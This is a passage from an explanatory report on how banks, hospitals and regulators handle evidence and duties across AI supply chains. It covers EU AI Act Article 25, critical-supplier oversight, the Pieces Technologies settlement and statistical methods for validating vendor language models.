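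The exemption for free and open-source tools and components does not cover general-purpose AI models, even free ones. If the software company downloads a free general-purpose model's weights and builds the loan software on them, Article 25 still calls for a written agreement with the model's supplier, which may not know that the software company exists. The download's licence is in writing, but it might not provide for any of the help the Article requires.

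The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers of tools, services, components and processes. The amendment did not add AI models to that list, which looks like an oversight. The omission is unfortunate because a small software company needs standard terms most when it negotiates with a large model developer.

#### Fines and dates

Under the 2026 amendment, authorities will be able to fine companies for breaching Article 25(2), on help from the original provider, or Article 25(4), on written agreements. The amendment adds both to a group of obligations for which the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. The amendment extends the lower limit to "small mid-caps",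 companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category.

Under the two limits, a model developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while a small software company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. The risk of a larger fine might encourage the developer to answer the software company's letters, though regulators rarely impose the maximum.

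It's less clear whether every supplier can be fined. The new entry covers the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator includes providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers and distributors. A developer of a general-purpose model is a provider under the Act. A company that only supplies an address-checking service may not fit any of these categories, so a fine against it could be open to challenge.

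Article 25 will apply to the loan software from 2 December 2027, along with most other rules for the uses on the Act's high-risk list. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. No company can breach these duties, or be fined for doing so, until the relevant date.

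If the software company launches its product before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once it significantly changes the design. According to the amendment's introductory text, this exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. If a bank buys an older product in 2029, the provider may therefore still have no duties under Article 25.

That reprieve could encourage a software company to put off improvements, but it may not be able to wait long if its product uses a hosted model. When the supplier retires the model, the company has to replace it, and an authority could reasonably treat the replacement as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have a deadline of 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them, which could matter to public hospitals.

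#### Device makers, drug makers and hospitals

When an AI system is a safety component of a medical device, Article 25 usually makes the device's manufacturer the AI's provider. For example, if a company sells a heart monitor under its own name with another company's AI inside, it has the provider's duties for that AI and can demand a written agreement with the AI's supplier. The hospital that buys the monitor is a deployer, like the bank.

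This may change before the rules apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt measures that specify where it will limit parts of the AI Act for products whose own safety law protects people at least as well. Article 25 is among the parts it may limit. Device makers would welcome fewer overlapping rules, but medical device law would then need to require AI suppliers to give them the same help. Otherwise, hospitals might end up with a device that looks safe but whose maker cannot find out enough about its model.

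Article 25 gives drug makers weaker support. EU medicines law is not among the product laws that make an AI system high-risk under the Act, and the amendment moved machinery to a group of products that most of the Act does not cover. One example is a filling machine that uses AI to stop when a worker's hand comes too close. Future rules under machinery law must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and quality systems, but they do not have to reflect Article 25. The machine's maker may therefore need an ordinary contract to get help from the model's supplier, and the drug maker remains answerable for the medicine.

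Article 25 at least places a duty on the developer, which knows how its model failed in testing and can tell every customer with almost no extra effort. The law firm DLA Piper describes the amendment as making the contractual supply chain more explicit. But the parties still have to negotiate what help is "necessary", and the software company will know to ask about merged cells only if the bank has mentioned its payslips.

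### Authorities supervise the supplier

A single bank has little influence over a cloud company, but a regulator with legal powers has more. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It designated four cloud companies from 13 July 2026 and five more suppliers in November. The Bank of England and the UK's two main financial regulators can then investigate these companies, demand information from them and set rules for the services they provide to the financial sector.

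The EU has a similar arrangement under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. In November 2025, the three European financial supervisory authorities designated 19 critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One of the authorities leads oversight of each supplier and can request documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

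The EU overseer's recommendations don't bind the supplier, which can decline to follow one if it explains why. As a last resort, a national authority can require financial firms to suspend their use of the service. If it did this with the host in the example, the host would lose a customer, but the bank would have the more urgent problem of going back to processing loans manually.

Financial firms keep their own duties under both arrangements. Even if the Treasury has designated its cloud host, a bank must still check whether its loan software works for its applicants and prepare for an outage. It cannot cite the designation as an answer to a loan applicant's complaint.

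The AI Office alone enforces the AI Act against an AI system's provider when the same company, or companies in one corporate group, develop both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. There are exceptions for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and for some systems that financial institutions provide. The AI Office can inspect the provider, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

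In the example, the software company and model developer are separate, so this rule does not apply and national authorities supervise the loan software. If the developer launched its own loan software, the AI Office would supervise that software, but the bank using it would remain under national supervision. A national regulator investigating the carpenter's refusal might then need the AI Office's cooperation to find out what the developer knew.

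In the US, federal agencies can also directly examine companies that perform certain services for banks, under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. In November 2025, the OCC asked for information about the difficulties that smaller banks have in overseeing important technology suppliers. Covington sees this as a sign of possible interest in more extensive direct regulation. It is only a hint so far, so a bank cannot base its supplier checks on it.

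Direct supervision is efficient when many firms depend on the same company. If 300 banks use one host, each might receive the same audit report and ask the same follow-up questions. One team of inspectors can instead examine the host's backup systems and interview its engineers. The team can also see that all 300 banks would fail together, which no bank can learn from its own contract.

For AI, though, this supervision covers only part of the problem. The UK and DORA arrangements mainly concern whether important services keep running and stay secure. The host could pass every inspection even if the loan software treated maternity pay as a permanent fall in income. The EU's first list also contained no company whose main business is training AI models, so financial supervisors might not directly oversee the developer in the example, even though they oversee its host. A host's presence on the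 list therefore doesn't justify a bank relaxing its own tests.

These arrangements are also designed for finance. They may make the service more reliable for a hospital on the same cloud, but they give health authorities no right to inspect the host. Each designation takes time, but a developer can become important to hundreds of banks within months if a popular software product switches to its model.

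### Bargaining power, money and the risk of withdrawal

The software company is in the most awkward position because it has the provider's duties under the AI Act but may be much smaller than both its customer and its suppliers. The bank can demand extensive promises before it signs, and the cloud company can refuse to change its standard terms. If the software company accepts both contracts, it may have promised the bank evidence that it has no right to obtain from the cloud company.

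The German AI association, in KIBV (2026), urged lawmakers in March to prevent firms from using contracts to push compliance obligations onto smaller providers. The final Article 25 contains no such ban. The possibility of a fine helps a little, because a small company can now tell a large supplier that both of them would break the law without an adequate agreement. But a regulator would still have to decide whether a vague agreement was adequate, and a small company may hesitate to report a supplier it still depends on.

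Banks worry about suppliers' power as well. In *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a paper on third-party risk management (TPRM), US bank trade groups support the agencies' 2023 guidance on supplier relationships and do not call for a large-scale revision. But they want the agencies to apply its principles consistently and fairly to both banks and service providers as those providers gain market power. Banks understandably like flexible guidance, which lets them decide how closely to question a supplier, but it doesn't give the supplier any reason to reply.

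The party best placed to know about a fault may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. The bank and a large developer can probably both afford to compensate the carpenter. But the software company may have to close if one fault affects thousands of applicants at 40 banks, even though its engineers could have prevented it. Making the bank answer first protects the carpenter from the risk that the software company can't pay. A later section on liability discusses whether the bank can recover the money from its suppliers.

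Suppliers might respond to heavier duties by withdrawing from regulated uses. The maker of a general office assistant could simply add a sentence to its terms that rules out high-risk use, and it would lose few customers, since most want help with letters and spreadsheets. A model developer that supplies the loan software has no such exemption from the written agreement, but it can refuse to sell its model for credit decisions. The software company might then use downloaded weights from a developer it cannot reach at all, and a rule meant to improve the company's information would have made it worse.

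How likely a developer is to turn away customers depends on how much the law requires of it. A duty to pass on known failures adds little work, because the developer already has the information, so it seems a poor reason to give up paying customers. But if the developer had to guarantee that the loan software treats the self-employed fairly, it could quite reasonably refuse the business, because it could not check the software's decisions without the bank's records.

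This favours dividing the duties by what each party can find out. The bank should answer to the carpenter for the decision, the developer should disclose the failures it knows about, and the software company should test how the parts work together. Public supervisors are best placed to deal with a host whose failure would stop hundreds of banks at once. Article 25 comes fairly close to this for suppliers' information, but the bank still depends on the software company to pass it on.

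Nobody yet knows how many suppliers would withdraw, because the duties in Article 25 do not apply to credit software until December 2027. The first evidence may come earlier, when developers revise their terms of use to prepare. A bank that signs a three-year contract for loan software today will still be using it when the duties begin, so it should ask the software company now what happens if the model's supplier stops permitting its use for lending.

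## Obtaining evidence from suppliers

Before a bank signs a contract for loan software, it wants to know whether the model's supplier will keep allowing the model to be used for lending, how often it misreads tables, what kind of accounts the developer trained it on, and who will warn the bank about faults discovered later. The software company can answer some of these questions, but the host or the model developer has the rest of the information, and the bank has no contract with either.

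### Direct exchange or link by link

Schnurr compares two ways to get this information to the system builder. In direct exchange, the builder deals with every supplier separately, so the software company would have one agreement with the host, another with the model developer and others with any suppliers of data or tools. In link-by-link exchange, each company deals only with the companies it buys from, so the developer informs the host and the host informs the software company.

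The wording of Article 25 favours direct exchange, since it mentions only agreements between a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers. Schnurr nevertheless prefers the link-by-link route, mostly for practical reasons. A software company can't sign an agreement with a developer it can't identify, or with one that doesn't know its model is being used. If the company buys a ready-made agent that contains four models and draws on two data services, direct exchange would require seven agreements, six of them with companies it has never dealt with, while the link-by-link route requires only one, with the agent's supplier. Schnurr adds that companies know their own part of the chain, can adapt quickly when it changes, and have more reason to cooperate with existing business partners.

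When the host has to ask the developer to answer a software company's question, Article 25 largely does not specify what the developer must provide to the host. That depends on the contract between the two, which the software company has probably never seen. Schnurr wants official guidance on how far up the supply chain the duty should extend.

Passing information from one supplier to the next can also be slow. Suppose the developer, the host and the software company each take two weeks to pass on a warning about merged cells. By the time the bank reads it, roughly 2,800 more people with that kind of payslip have applied. The warning may also have become less specific, and "misreads merged cells in scanned tables" could easily reach the bank as "minor improvements to document handling". This route therefore suits routine documents better than urgent warnings, which the developer could send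 to everyone in the chain at once.

### Information sent unasked or on request

The software company is unlikely to ask about merged cells if it has never heard of the problem. Schnurr recommends that suppliers send information unasked when the customer may not know that it exists or matters. To do this, the supplier must keep a channel open to every builder of a high-risk system that uses its product. Requests work better for questions that arise from one customer's use. If loan officers notice that the software mishandles maternity pay, the developer could hardly have known to warn them. Schnurr wants agreements to cover both unrequested information and requests.

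Schnurr reads Article 25 as covering only what the provider needs for a specific duty under the Act, so the supplier may decline questions that go further. He worries that suppliers with many customers would otherwise receive so many speculative requests that legitimate ones would have to wait. At a minimum, though, the supplier should hand over whatever the provider needs for compliance and cannot reasonably find out for itself. He also suggests that the more a part affects the system's risks, the more the provider may ask about it. For example, the provider could ask many more questions about the model that reads the carpenter's accounts than about the service that checks his postcode.

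A supplier is therefore likely to refuse a request such as "Send us everything you have on bias." The software company would do better to ask for error rates on tables with merged cells and to say which accuracy requirement it needs them for.

### Three channels for three degrees of secrecy

Schnurr matches the channel to how sensitive the information is. A supplier can publish general facts, such as what its product is for and how it broadly works. Publishing takes little effort, because the supplier answers once instead of writing to 500 builders, but the supplier should always state which version the information covers.

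He suggests exchanging test procedures and performance figures under a non-disclosure agreement. The bank should check that this agreement allows the software company to share the results with the bank, since an ordinary one might forbid it.

Some information is too sensitive to share even with customers, such as where the developer got its data or a security weakness it has not yet fixed. The developer could show this to a regulator or a trusted third party. An independent laboratory, for example, might read the training records and tell the software company only whether they meet an agreed standard.

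Schnurr finds a legal gap in this last channel. Article 25 requires the supplier, here the developer, to help the system's provider, here the software company, and gives no separate legal basis for helping somebody else instead. The contract can probably include a laboratory, because the software company still receives its verdict. But if the developer sends its records to a regulator and gives the software company nothing, it has helped an authority to which it owed nothing under that paragraph. Schnurr thinks official guidance could specify when such a disclosure fulfils the duty. Without that guidance, a developer that discloses its records only to the regulator may still be breaking the law once the duty applies.

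As a starting point for discussion, he also suggests a list of what suppliers might share for particular requirements of the Act. The right-hand column shows how his list applies to the loan software.

| Requirement | What the supplier should hand over | What the software company might discover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The product's intended purpose, the risks the supplier has identified, its measures against them and the scope of its tests | The developer never tested the model on credit decisions |
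| Data | The type and general content of the data, quality checks, bias corrections, known gaps and any bias results, with separate details for training, validation and test data | The training data contained few small traders' accounts |
| Accuracy | Average performance, how it varies between uses and over time, what makes it worse, how the supplier measured it, and known vulnerabilities | Accuracy falls sharply on scanned tables |
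| Monitoring after release | Newly found risks and limits, changes of purpose, fixes, and a contact who answers questions | The developer has learned that its model misreads some payslips |

### What suppliers write about their own products

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers of general-purpose models already have to give companies that intend to build on a model enough documentation for "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date and licence, the size and format of the inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data.

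From this list, the software company can find out whether the developer permits credit decisions and whether two years of accounts will fit into one message. It may not find out how often the model misreads a table, because the list doesn't include test results or error rates. The developer must record its evaluation results, but in separate documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request. The software company can still argue for more, because the list is only a minimum and a builder can hardly have a good understanding of a model's limitations if the developer doesn't disclose a serious one. The developer might reply that the details are trade secrets, which the Article also protects.

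If the bank only uses the finished product, it has no right to this documentation, so it should ask the software company for a copy. The software company may not have one if it built on a free and open-source model, because the Act exempts developers of such models from having to provide the documentation. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable and widely used models.

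Many developers also publish a model card, which may include scores on standard tests. The bank can learn from it what the developer thought worth measuring. The card doesn't normally cover the instructions, retrieval or answer checks that the software company adds, any of which could make the product better or worse than the model alone. The Financial Stability Board suggests that financial firms, authorities and suppliers could develop cards specifically for finance. Some large banks already send suppliers a standard disclosure form and ask for more detail when the use is riskier.

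The instructions for use are the document written for the bank itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must be clear and comprehensive and accompany every high-risk system. They have to cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that create risks and the arrangements for human oversight. The duty to provide them begins on the same two dates as the duties in Article 25, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. A bank that buys a system before the duty applies has to ask for the same contents by contract.

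An overall accuracy figure in the instructions can be correct but hide poor performance for a small group. Suppose the software company tests its product on a sample in which 5% of applicants are self-employed. If the software makes correct recommendations for 98% of employees but only 60% of self-employed applicants, such as the carpenter, its overall accuracy is still 96%. The Act requires providers to report performance for particular groups where appropriate, and the bank should insist on these figures for any group that makes up much of its business.

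### An accuracy claim made to hospitals

A Texas settlement has already addressed what a supplier owes its customers when it advertises an error rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, a hallucination being a false or misleading output. At least four Texas hospitals received its software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

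The state's attorney general alleged that Pieces' error rate was probably inaccurate and could have deceived the hospitals. His office announced a settlement with the company in September 2024 (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, and no court decided whether the figure was right. Healthcare Dive reports that the company said in a release that the settlement was not financial.

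Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that Pieces must explain what its metric means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor. Pieces must also give customers documentation on matters such as the data and models behind its products, their intended use and their known limitations. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could end it after one year on request.

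A hospital could hardly have checked the figure itself. To be 95% confident that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 notes, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 notes and find none. At 200 notes a day, that would take more than four years. A hospital that reads 3,000 notes and finds no such error can only rule out rates above about one in 1,000.

How the supplier defines its error rate matters just as much. If a note contains 20 statements and the supplier counts errors per statement, one severe error in 100,000 statements means one in every 5,000 notes. The supplier also decides which errors are "severe". So the hospital should ask what the supplier counted, who classified the errors and how many notes they read. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) suggests that buyers can turn the settlement's terms into questions for other AI suppliers. This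 seems useful because the settlement binds only one company.

The Texas attorney general also said that hospitals must consider whether AI products are appropriate and train their staff accordingly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

### Certificates and audits

An outside auditor can check some of a supplier's claims. For example, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is decent evidence that someone at the developer is responsible for handling a report about merged cells, but not that the model reads them correctly.

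The bank should also check the certificate's scope, because a developer might have certified the team behind its consumer chatbot but not the service that the loan software uses.

A right to audit lets the bank choose its own questions. The Financial Stability Board lists access, audit and information rights among the terms that contracts with AI suppliers should include. An auditor at the software company could open its test files, see which loan applications it used and repeat some of the tests. But the auditor would see only what was there on the day of the audit, and the bank's right normally covers only the software company unless the host and developer have also agreed to be audited. A small bank may also have nobody who knows what to look for, in which case the right is of little use.

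The Board says firms may use independent auditors and pooled audits, in which several customers share one inspection. If 40 banks that use the loan software split the cost of a €120,000 audit equally, each pays €3,000, and the software company hosts one audit team instead of 40. This could be the only way a small bank can afford to send an expert to inspect the company.

However, the 40 banks have to agree on what the auditors will examine, and they will probably choose matters that concern them all, such as security and testing procedures. The audit is unlikely to cover one bank's unusual payslips. That bank could join the pooled audit and separately test a few hundred of its own payslips.

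### Master files at the FDA

Medicine has a long-established way to use evidence that the buyer is not allowed to see. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets suppliers to drug and device makers lodge confidential information with it in a *master file*. Suppose a device maker sells software that measures tumours on scans, using a model trained by another company. The model developer could put its training records and test results in a master file and send the FDA a letter allowing the device maker to rely on them. The FDA's reviewers then read the file as part of the device maker's application. If they find a problem, they discuss the details with the developer, and the device maker's application may have to wait.

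The FDA does not approve the master file, and its reviewers generally read it only when an application refers to it. A developer that advertises that it has a master file has therefore shown only that it sent some documents to the FDA. Even after a favourable review, the device maker has to manage the risks of a model whose weaknesses it may never have read about, and the hospital knows even less about them.

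European medicines regulators deal with part of this problem by dividing the file on a medicine's active ingredient into two parts. The ingredient's maker gives the drug maker the open part, which should contain enough for the drug maker to take responsibility for the medicine. Only the authorities see the restricted part, which contains the valuable details of the manufacturing process. An AI developer could similarly put known failures in the open part and the sources of its training data in the restricted part.

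The arrangement would be harder to copy for banks. The FDA has a reason to read the file because it reviews many devices before their makers can sell them. Normally, nobody outside the software company has to approve loan software before a bank uses it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit-assessment system generally carries out the required assessment itself. A bank regulator might therefore never read the confidential information a developer sends it.

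### Stating the conditions of use

A supplier often designs a car part before it knows which car the part will go into. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, such a part is a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, then designs and tests the part on that basis. The integrator, the company that puts the part into a car, has to check whether the assumptions hold for that car.

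The maker of a chip for electric steering might assume that a separate circuit will detect a frozen chip within 10 milliseconds. If the car maker's circuit takes 50, the car maker can fit a faster one, ask for a different chip, or show by analysis that the car is still safe. It can't rely on the supplier's test results alone, because they depend on detection within 10 milliseconds.

The same method would suit the loan software, because the developer knows the model and the bank knows its applicants. Suppose the developer states that it tested the model only on tables with one value in each cell. The software company passes this on to the bank, which finds in its records that 2,000 applicants a month send payslips with merged cells. The software company can then split the cells before the model reads them, or send those applications to staff, without the bank or the developer having revealed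 anything confidential.

An acceptable use policy is a poor substitute for a specific statement of the developer's assumptions. If the developer writes "We assume that a person compares every extracted income figure with the original document", the bank can check whether this happens, and may well find that it doesn't when staff are busy. A clause such as "Customers must not rely on outputs without appropriate review" gives the developer legal protection, but nobody can test it.

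The method works only for assumptions the supplier has noticed. An engineer can list most of what a steering chip needs from the car around it, but a language model may depend on things its developer never thought about, such as the usual order of columns in a payslip. The bank still needs its own tests to find these dependencies, but it can start with the conditions on the developer's list.

### When the evidence does not arrive

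A developer may give no figures for merged cells and no list of assumptions, and the software company may have nothing to add. The Financial Stability Board's twelfth practice, on risks from suppliers, covers this situation. According to DIGIT's summary, the final October version added material on third-party risks but kept the practice's main topics from the June draft, including performance, transparency, data quality and business continuity.

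The bank then needs compensating controls. Besides extra testing, a narrower first use and closer human review, the Financial Stability Board's June draft mentions comparison with a benchmark and stricter approval for certain actions. It also mentions warranties (the supplier's promises that something is true) and indemnities (its promises to pay if things go wrong).

The bank should choose a control that makes up for the specific information it is missing. It doesn't know how often the software misreads merged cells, so it could test the software on 500 payslips with merged cells whose correct figures staff have already checked. If the software gets 60 wrong, the error rate is 12%. This figure is probably more useful than the developer's would have been, because it comes from the bank's own applicants. The bank could then exclude payslips with merged cells from the first release.

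Closer human review can take a lot of staff time, even though it sounds simpler. If the bank sent all 2,000 of these applications to staff each month, the officers' workload would rise from 1,200 applications to almost 3,000, even allowing for the 240 or so that would have gone to them anyway at the usual referral rate. The bank could sustain this only temporarily, and the Board suggests that more intense oversight may be temporary.

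An indemnity compensates the bank for its losses if the software company can afford to pay, but it doesn't get the carpenter his loan. Asking for a warranty before signing can be more useful, because if the software company refuses to promise that its product reads merged cells correctly, the bank learns something that the documentation left out.

Some missing facts have no good substitute. For example, the bank cannot determine by testing the software whether the developer had a legal right to the personal data used to train it. The bank can ask for a warranty or an independent auditor's opinion. If it gets neither and the risk exceeds its limits, it may have to take the Board's last option and refuse the product.

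Rejecting a supplier over unanswered questions gets harder the longer the bank waits. After a six-month trial, the loan officers know the software, the manager has promised savings, and a vague letter from the supplier starts to look acceptable. The bank should therefore write down before the trial which questions the supplier must answer to avoid rejection.

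## Validating a model that cannot be inspected

The bank still has to find out how well the loan software works on its own applicants, whatever the suppliers have sent. It can't read the model's code or search its training data, so it will learn most by running applications through the model and checking the results.

SR 26-2, the US bank regulators' guidance on models, splits validation into three components. They are useful even for generative AI, which the guidance doesn't cover. *Conceptual soundness* is whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense for the job. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what happened. *Ongoing monitoring* repeats these checks as customers, products or markets change.

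| Component | What the bank can do without the supplier's code | What it still needs from suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Judge the design of the product around the model, change one fact in an application to see its effect, compare the results with another model's | The choice of training data, the developer's assumptions and its own tests |
| Outcomes analysis | Nearly all of it, using past applications and repayment records | Permission to run the tests |
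| Ongoing monitoring | Most of it, using live applications and a fixed test set | Notice of changes |

Reviewing conceptual soundness suffers most when the bank can't inspect the model. The bank can decide that a language model shouldn't add up a trader's income because an ordinary program does sums more reliably, but it can't assess training data that nobody has described. The Federal Reserve accepts that for some models, measuring what drives the outputs or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them.

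The bank can measure what affects the model's outputs without seeing inside it. It might take 300 applications from carpenters, change "carpenter" to "electrician" in each, and leave every figure the same. If 20 recommendations change, and rerunning the original applications changes only two, the applicant's trade is probably influencing the result.

Outcomes analysis doesn't require access to the model's code, but it is slow for lending because a borrower may stop paying three years after the bank approves the loan. The bank also needs something it can check within a week, such as whether the software read each applicant's income correctly. Misread incomes will cause some bad lending decisions, although software that reads every income correctly can still make bad ones.

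### Stating the use and setting pass marks

The most exact test procedure in this field comes from *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for drug factories. European regulators wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates. The draft would exclude language models from all critical work, but its test procedure suits them rather well.

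The procedure starts with a detailed description of how the software will be used, including all the common and rare variations in the data. Someone who knows the work has to approve this description before testing starts. A bank might write that the software assesses loans of up to €25,000 for employees and sole traders who send payslips or two years of accounts. It would also list difficult cases, such as maternity pay, seasonal income, handwritten accounts and payslips with merged cells. Staff handle any application that falls outside the description.

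The bank then sets the pass marks, also before testing. If it learns that the software misreads 3% of incomes before it decides what error rate is acceptable, 3% will tend to look acceptable.

Annex 22 would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. But Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. To measure its own, the bank could give its loan officers 500 old applications and have senior colleagues establish the correct incomes. If the officers misread 1%, the software's error rate has to be 1% or lower.

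The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objects that AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison is impossible. That could be true of an agent that searches registers no officer ever searched, but it doesn't seem to apply to reading a payslip.

The bank needs to score each type of mistake separately. Referring a good applicant to staff takes up half an hour of an officer's time, but if the bank refuses him, he may lose his van. A single accuracy figure would hide a few bad refusals among hundreds of correct decisions.

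### A test set the supplier has not seen

Published examples make poor tests of a language model because developers train these models on enormous collections of text, which may include the examples. A model trained on the test questions may reproduce memorized answers, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it will handle the next applicant.

Under Annex 22, nobody who helps to develop or train the model should have had access to the test data. The data should be kept in one controlled place, with no copies elsewhere and a log of who opened it. If a company is too small to separate its staff this way, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't. Companies also have to record when and how many times they used the test data.

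Drapeau argues that users of an outside language model can't meet this standard, because they can't show that their test cases, or documents much like them, were absent from training data they have never seen. He's right that they can't prove this, but the bank can come close by testing on last month's applications, which are confidential and didn't exist when the developer trained the model. Similar documents will have been in the training data, but that matters less because the software will also process similar documents in real use.

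The software company is probably the bigger danger. Suppose the bank finds 12 misread payslips and sends them to the company, which adjusts its instructions until the product reads all 12 correctly. Testing on those payslips again proves very little, because they have now been used to develop the product. The bank should keep a second batch that it has shown to nobody. Running any batch through a hosted model also sends it to the host, so the contract has to forbid suppliers from training on it.

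Somebody has to decide the correct answer for each test case, and a mistake in that answer can look like a mistake by the software. Annex 22 suggests having several experts check the answers independently. It discourages test data generated by AI and requires the firm to justify every case it leaves out. If a bank drops 40 blurred scans from its test as "unrepresentative" but still accepts blurred scans in practice, the test is easier than the software's actual work.

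### How many cases are enough

Suppose the bank tests 300 independent applications and the software reads every income correctly. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the bank may have been lucky. If the rate is *p*, the chance of getting 300 correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such luck would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

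If a bank checks a random sample of 300 cases and finds no misread incomes, it can say with 95% confidence that the software misreads no more than about 1% of incomes. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate.

When errors occur, the bank has to add up the chances of seeing that many errors or fewer. With *k* errors in *n* cases, the upper bound is the value of *p* that solves:

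Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. A spreadsheet can find *p* in a moment.

| Errors in 300 cases | Error rate in the test | 95% upper bound | Misread incomes a month at that bound, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 160 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 210 |
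| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 260 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 350 |

A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. To show that the rate is no more than 1%, the bank needs 473 cases if it finds one error and 773 if it finds three. It has to choose the number of cases in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough.

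A small test also makes the bank likely to reject good software. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, the software has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. With 2,000 cases, the bank can allow up to 12 errors and still show a rate below 1%, and the same software would pass about 79% of the time. The larger test is worth the extra work if the bank is able to check that many answers.

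All this depends on the cases being independent. Suppose the 300 applications came through only 30 accountants, each using a single layout for all their clients. If the software either handles a layout or doesn't, the bank has effectively tested 30 cases, and the upper bound is nearly 10%. The bank should draw applications at random from several months and limit how many come from the same source.

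### Running the same application again

Because a language model can give different answers to the same application, one run per application isn't enough. If the software misjudges a carpenter's accounts in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have an 89% chance of catching it.

Repeated runs also show whether errors are random or consistent. If the overall error rate is 1%, the software may have a 1% chance of getting any applicant wrong, in which case anyone who applies again will probably get the right answer. Or it may get the same 1% of applicants wrong every time, so applying again won't help them. Consistent errors are worse for the people affected but easier to investigate, because those people probably have something in common.

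Repeating runs on the same applications doesn't replace testing more applications. If the bank runs 100 applications three times each, it gets 300 results but has tested only 100 different applications. If the software always fails on a certain kind of payslip, the bank had 100 chances to find one. If it found none, such payslips could still appear in up to about 3% of applications, at 95% confidence.

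The bank could set a separate pass mark for consistency, such as requiring at least 98% of applications to get the same recommendation in all five runs. Some hosts let customers switch off the random choice of words, which reduces the variation. Small differences can remain because the way the host's computers group requests affects the rounding in their calculations. Consistent results can also be wrong, since the software may misread merged cells the same way in every run.

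### Testing the whole product, group by group

The developer may have tested its model on typed tables, while the bank's applicants send photographs of crumpled payslips. The bank should therefore test the whole process, from the photograph to the result the loan officer sees, using the same model version, instructions and filters as the live service.

Drug makers already test sterile filling lines like this. Drapeau says they replace the medicine with a liquid that supports microbial growth, and the usual staff carry out the whole process, including routine interventions. The result applies to the room, equipment and people together. He has seen such a test fail because of an operator's technique, with nothing wrong with the equipment.

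If the loan software fails, the bank can often narrow down the cause without seeing any code. It can type in the figures from the misread payslips instead of using the scans. If the errors disappear, the problem is in the scanning, which the software company can probably fix without the model developer.

Next, the bank has to look at groups of applicants separately. If 5% of its applicants are self-employed, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Even with no errors among those 15, the upper bound on their error rate is 18%. To lower that bound to 1%, the bank needs about 300 self-employed applicants, and another 300 for every other group it cares about.

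Six groups would take 1,800 cases, which is fewer than the larger test above. But the self-employed would then make up a sixth of the test and only a twentieth of real applicants, so the bank has to weight the results before it calculates an overall rate. It also has to allow for luck, because even if all six groups had a true error rate of 1%, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one of them showed no errors.

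Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a European drug company that built a tool to classify factory incidents by risk. The company trained it on data from a site that made sterile products, but also used it at a packaging site, where nobody had tested it. When the tool found no familiar words such as "sterile", it rated the incident medium or low, although some deserved a high rating. Staff approved every classification because each looked plausible on its own. The company discovered the error only when it compared several months of results by site.

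### A second method, a list of limits and a signature

For a benchmark, the bank can run the same applications through a simple scoring formula, or have officers assess them without seeing the software's answers. If the software and the benchmark disagree on 140 of 2,000 applications, senior staff can study those 140 closely and review a smaller sample of the rest. Another language model is a weaker check because it may have been trained on much the same text and make the same mistakes.

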